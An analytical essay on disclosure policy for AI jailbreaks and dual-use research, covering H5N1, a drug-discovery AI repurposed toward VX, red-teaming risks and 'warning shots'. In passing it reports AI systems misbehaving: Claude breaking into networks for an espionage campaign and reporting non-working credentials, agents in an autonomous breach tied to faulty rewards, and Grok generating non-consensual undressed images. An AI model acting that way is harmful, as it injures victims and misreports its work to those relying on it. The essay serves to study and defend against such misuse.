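- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person. Just learning that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
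- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is especially dangerous.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a way of organising work.

The exact text of a jailbreak is mainly a data hazard. Anthropic's 2025 account contained few technical details, so any risk came mostly from the idea and the template, and removing those details would not have removed that risk.

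Hiding information can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it in the 1980s. Bostrom does not try to estimate how common these harms are or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, which would require a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain.

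### When publishing helps defence more than attack

In computer security, publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this experience may not carry over to AI. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the staged release had borrowed arguments from computer security.

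| Question | Favours publishing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Most could find it themselves | Few could find it themselves |
| Could attackers use it? | They would still need rare skills or equipment | The publication contains nearly everything they need |
| Would defenders learn something new? | They don't know about the weakness | They already know about it |
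| Is there an effective defence? | A small change removes the weakness | Nobody knows how to stop the attack |
| Can the defence spread? | One organisation can apply it for everyone | Millions of people must change what they do |

Publishing helps some attackers much more than others. Beginners may not understand a paper, and the most capable attackers may not need it. The people in between, who could use a finding but not discover it, gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researcher releases. Working code helps less skilled people, while a new scientific insight mostly helps those who were already close to discovering it themselves.

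Software flaws usually do well in this comparison because a supplier can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Physical locks do badly because their flaws can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete fix was to stop using such systems. Many AI scams exploit habits that are just as hard to change, such as recognising people by voice. Criminals once exploited this habit by using an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone.

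Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing findings would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. This conclusion is weakest for jailbreaks of online services, which resemble software flaws because the developer can fix them centrally, and stronger for scams that anyone can run with a downloaded model.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same result. If every team reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

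### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but more than half of the known human cases have been fatal. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The headlines that followed created an attention hazard before anyone had decided which details to publish.

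The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. In February 2012, the World Health Organization advised publishing both in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The board changed its position in March, after the researchers revised their papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's with further clarifications, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

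The two sides agreed on most principles but disagreed about the facts. The majority thought the papers would not let anyone quickly make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought Fouchier's paper would. The majority also expected the findings to help health authorities watch for dangerous mutations. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to benefit from them soon and that natural viruses might evolve differently. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the board disagreed about whether attackers and defenders could use the information.

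The mistaken belief that ferrets had died after catching the altered virus through the air had added to the alarm. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that *Science*, the journal considering Fouchier's paper, said the revised version would make clear that these ferrets had not died. Outside experts could not correct the mistake while the paper was secret.

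Later evidence gives each side some support. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) reports that this kind of research has informed surveillance and planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East. No known attack has used the papers, but that is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. By the rule of three, 14 years without an attack are still compatible with a yearly chance of attack of up to about 20%.

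Scientists have also found safer ways to study dangerous mutations. *Deep mutational scanning of H5 hemagglutinin to inform influenza virus surveillance* (Dadonaite, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) measured how mutations in a key H5 protein affect several traits linked to pandemic risk. The experiments used pseudoviruses, which carry the protein but cannot spread like the real virus. This greatly reduces the danger of a laboratory accident, but the published results could still be an information hazard.

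Both sides of the board wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them, but none existed. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how US officials instead moved the decision to before the research was funded. From 2013, the health department had to review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. It had to confirm that no safer method could answer the question, and to expect that the results would be widely shared. Whether a result would be too dangerous to share should be decided before anyone produces it. However, the US policies up to 2024 covered only government-funded research.

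### An AI drug-discovery tool that proposed toxic molecules

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had never considered the question. They redirected their software to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The company described the test in a 2022 article with co-authors from Spiez and King's College London.

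*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of cancer drug research, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, not that the new molecules were toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) describe the result as a wake-up call but add that an attacker would find it easier to use traditional chemical weapons, because methods for making them are already known. Their assessment makes the result seem less alarming, but it is not fully independent, because one of them also co-wrote the 2022 article that reported the experiment.

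The researchers tried to limit what attackers could learn from the article. Ekins, the company's head, says in the presentation *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez reviewed the article before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers later removed more details. This reduced the data hazard, but the article still contained the idea, which was its main point. Similar software was already freely available, so a capable chemist needed little more than the idea.

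Defenders also mostly gained awareness. Ekins lists invitations from the White House, arms-control bodies and universities, a call from the FBI, and coverage in major newspapers. This is good evidence that the warning reached people who could act on it, but not that they prevented any misuse. Ekins still asks whether the experiment should have happened. The company could have warned the same officials privately that such a tool might be easy to redirect, but they might not have taken the warning seriously without the demonstration.

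### The anthrax letters and the spread of dangerous skills

Defence programmes also train people, and a trained person can become an attacker. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American media offices and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), a report on a later review by the National Research Council. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

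The research council's panel found that the FBI had correctly identified the strain of anthrax, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), but that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI had traced it to a flask in Ivins's care. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the panel's vice-chair said the science supported this link but did not prove it. The panel did not contradict the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible, according to the Associated Press (2011). The case against him also included other evidence, such as his late-night work in the laboratory, but the case remains circumstantial.

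If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect Americans from anthrax gave the attacker skills and material. The government responded to the attack by funding more biodefence research and more high-security laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) acknowledges that such laboratories help prepare for an attack but could also supply materials for one.

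Suppose 5,000 people have the necessary skills and access, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. On average, there would be one attack every 20 years. If the government doubled the number of people without changing who it hired or how it supervised them, there would be one every 10 years. The larger programme would have to prevent enough outside attacks, or save enough victims, to make up for the additional attack every 20 years. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from one disputed case.

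Red-teaming AI creates a smaller version of this problem, because it teaches people to get past safeguards and some testers use models that have none. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting testers and monitoring their work, but they also need enough outsiders to find weaknesses their own staff miss.

### Publication, coordinated disclosure, private sharing and silence

Someone who discovers a weakness has four basic choices.

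| Choice | Who learns of it | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone at once | Many defenders can act quickly and attackers gain little | Attackers act before defenders are ready |
| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can repair it, then everyone | A few organisations can repair it within weeks | The deadline arrives before the repair |
| Private sharing | Selected defenders | A small group can work on a slow remedy | The information leaks, or people who need it never receive it |
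| Silence | Only the finder | Rediscovery is very unlikely and nobody could act on the warning | Someone else discovers it and defenders are unprepared |

Coordinated disclosure relies on a supplier that can fix the problem before the deadline, but in biology there is often no supplier and no quick fix. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that their altered mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice, and people disagreed about whether the study should have been published in full. Critics feared that the finding would help someone alter smallpox, but others credited the warning with encouraging work on drugs, since a vaccine alone might not be enough.

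Withholding dangerous findings can also do harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not stop. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, but this limited how many teams could study the toxin or develop a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria that made it, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that secrecy probably delayed this discovery.

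People can also split information among the four choices. For example, a developer might publish the general type of a jailbreak, send examples to other developers, and keep the most harmful answers to itself.

### A decision rule

The choice depends on what attackers gain, what defenders gain, and how quickly a repair reaches the people at risk. Publishing does less harm than silence if:

(K + N) × repair time after publication < K × repair time without it

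K is the expected harm per day from attackers who already know of the weakness or will soon discover it. N is the additional harm per day from attackers who would learn of it from the publication. Publication helps defenders by shortening repair time. The same calculation works for private sharing, with N as the harm from leaks.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that attackers already use successfully ten times a day. If the tester stays silent, the developer will take 30 days to block it. If the tester publishes it, the developer will block it in two days, but attackers will succeed 100 more times a day until then. If the tester tells the developer privately, the developer will block it in three days.

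Suppose people who already know about the biological finding are expected to cause one unit of harm a year. A remedy will take ten years if the finder stays silent, five if the finder publishes in full, and six if the finder tells selected vaccine researchers. Publication adds four units of harm a year, and leaks from private sharing add half a unit.

| Finding | Choice | Calculation | Expected harm before repair |
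|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Silence | 10 × 30 | 300 successes |
| Jailbreak | Full publication | (10 + 100) × 2 | 220 successes |
| Jailbreak | Coordinated disclosure | 10 × 3 | 30 successes |
| Biological finding | Silence | 1 × 10 | 10 units |
| Biological finding | Full publication | (1 + 4) × 5 | 25 units |
| Biological finding | Private sharing | (1 + 0.5) × 6 | 9 units |

Coordinated disclosure is best for the jailbreak. Before publishing, the tester should also warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, no fix will reach every copy, so the exact text may be better left unpublished.

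Private sharing is only slightly better than silence for the biological finding. If leaks added one unit of harm a year instead of half a unit, the total would rise to 12 and silence would be better. The finder should therefore share with few people at first, and only if they can work on a remedy. A fixed 90-day deadline would make little sense, because it would force full publication years before the remedy was ready.

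These numbers are invented, and real estimates may be off by a factor of ten or more. When the estimates are poor and the possible harm is severe, it is safer to start with the narrowest disclosure that still gets work on a remedy started, because the finder can share more later but can't take back a publication. Lewis and colleagues also argue for caution under uncertainty, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. The rule leaves out the wider benefits of open science, which may justify publishing when the security risk is small.

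### When capable attackers already know

Opponents of secrecy argue that it leaves defenders ignorant of weaknesses that the most dangerous attackers already know about. If so, K is large and N is small in the rule, and publication is better whenever it speeds up the repair. The argument is strong when many attackers are already using a weakness, and when the finder cannot identify everyone who needs to know about it.

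Shevlane and Dafoe reply that defenders have to consider all possible attackers, not just the most capable ones. A state laboratory may learn nothing from a paper that would help a small group a great deal. AI makes this harder to judge. A good model can help less skilled people apply a published finding, so one that was safe to publish five years ago may now be usable by more people. A model can also help others rediscover an unpublished finding, so it may not stay secret as long.

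Sharing a finding privately can inform defenders without informing everyone. This suits a biological finding because only a few laboratories could develop a remedy. It would do little against a new kind of bank fraud, because no confidential list could include every clerk and customer a fraudster might approach. They need a public warning that describes what the fraudster will say, but the warning doesn't have to explain how the fraudster got a chatbot to help.

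## Whether small failures help prevent large ones

People report incidents, red-team AI systems and issue public warnings in the hope that small failures will help people prevent larger ones. The argument for this has five premises.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Smaller failures come before larger ones | Defenders have nothing to learn from before the first disaster |
| 2. People notice the smaller failures and explain them correctly | Nobody reacts, or defenders fix the wrong thing |
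| 3. The lessons apply to larger attacks | Defenders get better at stopping scams, but weapons work stays as easy as before |
| 4. The response arrives in time | Defenders know what to do, but attackers act first |
| 5. The response does not create a greater risk | People end up worse off than if nobody had reacted |

The argument can be weak even if each of its five premises is fairly convincing. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chances depend on the kind of misuse and are much higher for scams than for biological weapons.

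### Do small attacks come first?

For fraud, hacking and fake images, small attacks clearly do come first, because they are so common. Suppose that limited attacks of some kind happen twice a year on average and catastrophic ones once every 20 years. If the two are independent, the chance that a limited attack comes first is:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.05) ≈ 0.98

But some attacks may have no limited version. Someone who releases a contagious disease cannot control how far it spreads, so the first successful attack could also be the worst. If limited attacks were as rare as catastrophic ones, the chance of seeing a limited one first would fall to 50%. Defenders would then have to learn mainly from failed attempts and tests.

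People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a smaller failure that could prompt action while there is still time. They mostly have misaligned AI systems in mind, but many of their arguments also apply to misuse. *Preparing for a warning shot* cautiously defends the idea and argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume that no warning would come. AI models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a dangerous plan may partly succeed and then fail in public. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, Claude broke into real networks but also reported login details that did not work.

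### Noticing and explaining a failure

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues for halting the development of more capable general AI, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. One is that people can see AI was involved. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help might not meet this condition. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus may carry no trace of an AI model's advice. The developer's conversation logs could show whether the model helped, but only if the developer kept and shared them. A classifier that failed to block the dangerous requests may also have failed to flag them for storage.

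People who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it was a warning or a minor bug. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, one expert took the breach as evidence that catastrophic risk from AI is real and present. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead pointed to faulty reward functions and objected to the word "rogue". The first explanation suggests limiting what models can do, while Khlaaf's suggests designing better tests. METR's investigation later supplied evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but only because OpenAI gave its investigators access.

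### What failed rocket launches taught

Organisations seem to learn most from failures that nobody can deny. Earlier research had found that organisations improve with experience, but it was unclear whether they were learning from their successes or their failures. *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined how each was related to later performance in organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. These organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer.

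The study also found that the size of a failure affected how much organisations learned. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) goes further, saying that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. If so, small failures may not be enough. Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts* reports that Madsen nevertheless advises organisations to look for lessons in smaller, less damaging mistakes.

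The space shuttle shows why that advice is hard to follow. In October 2002, foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. At Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam from the tank made a hole in the shuttle's wing, and all seven astronauts died on the way home. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews only after those deaths, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* describes. NASA had known about the Atlantis foam strike, but the good outcome made the danger look smaller, as in the near-miss experiments.

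The launch study is an imperfect guide to misuse. It found a pattern in historical records and could not assign failures at random. It also studied rockets, which do not adapt to fixes as people who misuse AI can. Engineers can also take a rocket apart to see why it failed, which is harder to do with an AI model. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligent AI, emphasises this difference. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires, a leaky cooling line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. AI developers cannot examine a model's failures in that detail, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

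That criticism is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier to stop most altered versions of a jailbreak from a single example, without knowing exactly why the jailbreak worked. Lessons can therefore carry over between attacks of the same kind, but there is much less reason to expect them to carry over to other kinds. Training a classifier on thousands of scams barely helps it detect dangerous virology requests. Some general lessons do carry over, such as the need to examine related requests together, which would have helped against both the bank fraudster and the rocket group in Yemen.

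### When a disaster changes politics

Developers can retrain a classifier on their own, but larger changes often need political support. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw more public and official attention to a problem. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 caused highly visible damage and ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island accident produced fewer concrete political results, because its effects were harder to see and politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power. But the nuclear companies founded INPO within a year of the accident, so a failure can change an industry even when it does little to change the law.

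The response to a failure also depends on who is organised. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after such an event. People who already have a workable proposal are better able to take advantage of it. *Preparing for a warning shot* therefore recommends deciding in advance how to respond. It also argues that a visible failure makes regulation easier to defend, because politicians no longer have to act on a prediction alone.

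Critics doubt that a small failure would prompt the right response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that a serious AI-assisted cyberattack would increase demand for AI in defence but create little pressure to slow AI development. It cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, as one that people noticed. Criminals disrupted the company's billing systems, the company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little lasting impression outside the security community.

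The Colonial case also supports the defenders. Within three weeks, the TSA, which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. A critic who wants to halt the development of more capable AI would count a similar rule for AI as a failure, while someone who wants banks and developers to share warnings would count it as progress. The two sides disagree partly because they hope for responses of very different sizes. There is fairly good evidence that small failures lead to modest responses, but only weak evidence that they lead to drastic ones.

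#### Why a warning may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone would not slow a race to build very powerful AI. In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each company 20, so the expected cost to each is 4. Winning is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and losing is worth −4, a difference of 10. If a warning shot convinces both companies that a disaster would cost each of them 40, the expected cost rises to 8, so winning is worth 2 and losing −8. The difference is still 10, so neither company has less reason to race.

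A warning shot can even speed the companies up. Suppose each company believes the risk would be 10% if it won but 30% if its rival won. Winning is then worth 14 more than losing before the warning and 18 more after it, so each has more reason to hurry. In the paper's model, a warning shot helps only if it changes what the companies stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for harm to outsiders.

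Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. In early August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the US government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. But The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* traces the alarm in Congress to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His resignation seems to have moved politicians more than the breach did. The heads of both companies then supported a slower pace, which the model would not predict, although voicing support is much easier than slowing down. President Trump replied that the United States could not afford to lose to China. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers had new proposals, but none had become law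 by early December.

### The Grok images

A case from early 2026 is a better test for misuse, because both the harm and AI's involvement were obvious. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics analysed images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Another AI model judged that 81% of these people appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

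| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | The British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it four days to explain itself |
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
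| 6 February | A British law against creating intimate images of adults without consent took effect |
| 14 October | Ofcom moved its investigation into a new phase, without a decision |

Grok changed within three weeks, but the fix was incomplete. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed its inquiry to illegal content and complaints.

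The law changed quickly because Parliament had already passed the offence in June 2025, and the government only had to bring it into force. Enforcement has been much slower. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*), but it must first gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. These steps protect companies from unfair penalties, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open nine months after it began.

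The inquiry also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. Because of the Act's limits, the inquiry covers X but not xAI, which makes Grok, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. A company might therefore be investigated for spreading an image but not for building the tool that made it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

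Visible harm therefore changed both a product and the law, but under conditions that most misuse does not share. Anyone could see the images and tell which chatbot had made them, and the victims could recognise themselves. AI-assisted bank fraud usually has none of these features.

### The time before a capability spreads

A nine-month inquiry may be acceptable when one company controls the product, but it is a more serious problem when others are about to offer the same capability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most on computing. Better chips and methods make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given ability, so more people can afford one. They also let the biggest spenders build more capable models.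 Those companies can therefore study a new capability, warn others and help build defences before it becomes widely available.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that stopping capabilities from spreading becomes harder and more intrusive as costs fall, and that governments should instead use the buffer to prepare. Preparing could mean repairing software to guard against hacking, or better screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological misuse.

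The buffer is useful only if it is longer than the time defenders need:

time to spare = lag before the capability spreads − time to detect the danger and respond

Suppose it takes four months to discover and confirm that a new model can do something dangerous, and three more to put a defence in place. With a nine-month lag before attackers get the same capability, defenders finish two months early. With a five-month lag, attackers have the capability for two months before the defence is ready. Harm builds up daily during those two months, as it does before a developer fixes a jailbreak.

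Estimates of the real lag are close to these numbers. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Two months earlier, it had estimated that models small enough to run on a powerful home computer matched the leading models of six to 12 months before. Both figures come from general tests of ability, so the lag for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter. A company can do well on a popular test without matching its rivals on harder work. Distillation from a leading model can shorten the lag.

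Defenders also gain time if a developer finds a danger during training and then holds the model back. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, but almost seven months later most of its reports of flaws still had no known patch. The delay was mainly in repairs, so adding people to fix software would have gained defenders more time than adding researchers to look for flaws.

### Responses that make things worse

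A timely response doesn't help if it does more harm than the danger. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural disasters. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a 2008 study by Birkland and a co-author found that this shift did more to erode the disaster management that failed in Hurricane Katrina than the division of power between federal and state governments did. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it moved most of its investigators to biological weapons cases after one frightening case and stopped looking closely at fraud.

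A failure can also strengthen the case for building the technology that caused it. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then insist on rushing to build a better AI for pandemic defence. That response might be right if defenders gained more from the new model than attackers did. Defenders can gain from a new model, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. But a company that profits from the model should not be the only one to judge whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

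Publicity can also give attackers ideas and turn a technical question into a partisan one. The same supplement argues that COVID-19 should have led governments to restrict the riskiest virus research even if there was only a small chance that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic. As of August 2025, such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, and the political fight over the virus's origin may have made agreement harder.

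### Allowing harm in order to learn

The idea that small failures can prevent large ones can be used to argue that people should welcome them. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an argument that small and medium-sized catastrophes are useful because they reveal weaknesses and prompt precautions, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. Bostrom calls this reasoning callous and does not endorse it. It belongs to a wider group of arguments meant to get a better reaction from people by exploiting their biases than an honest case would get.

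Bostrom suggests that people who use a message or an event to influence politics may only need to predict its near-term effects, even if they can't predict what will happen once others have ignored, distorted or exploited it. But he sees a possible moral case against such tactics. People find it harder to trust what others say if everyone tries to outwit everyone else. *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Haggstrom, 2014) uses the term "nightmare scenario" for a public debate in which nobody can tell what anyone really believes. A red team that exaggerated its findings to frighten politicians would move public debate in that direction, and its next warning would be easier to dismiss.

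Learning from an attempt is very different from allowing one in order to learn. Anthropic's analysis of the break-ins that GTG-1002 had already carried out did the victims no further harm. If Anthropic had left the attackers' accounts open for another month to observe more techniques, it would have used new victims as a source of information without their consent. The Tuskegee study is a notorious example of this wrong in medicine. Starting in 1932, US government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The study ended only in 1972, after journalists exposed it.

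An investigator may want to wait a few hours before banning a fraudster, because an immediate ban could warn unidentified accomplices. A short delay can be justified if it is likely to protect the people it puts at risk and the investigator warns or shields any known targets in the meantime. It is better still to let the attacker continue against a decoy, so that there is no real victim. The hope that a worse outcome would persuade politicians to act cannot justify a delay, because the victim's loss would be certain, while the benefit would depend on a long chain of other people's decisions.

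Some failures would be impossible to recover from, however well people understood them afterwards. Adler's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that engineers who lose a spacecraft can try again after a few years, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A failure to control superintelligent AI might leave nobody to try again. A highly contagious biological weapon could also do irreversible damage. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that people might pass the point of no return without realising it, so a warning would have to come earlier to be useful.

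Even if a developer learned enough from each disaster to cut the remaining risk by 90%, the first disaster would be no less likely. For harm on this scale, a developer has to base its safeguards on tests with harmless stand-ins and on analysis of what an attacker could do. If these cannot show that the risk is acceptably low, it should withhold the capability.
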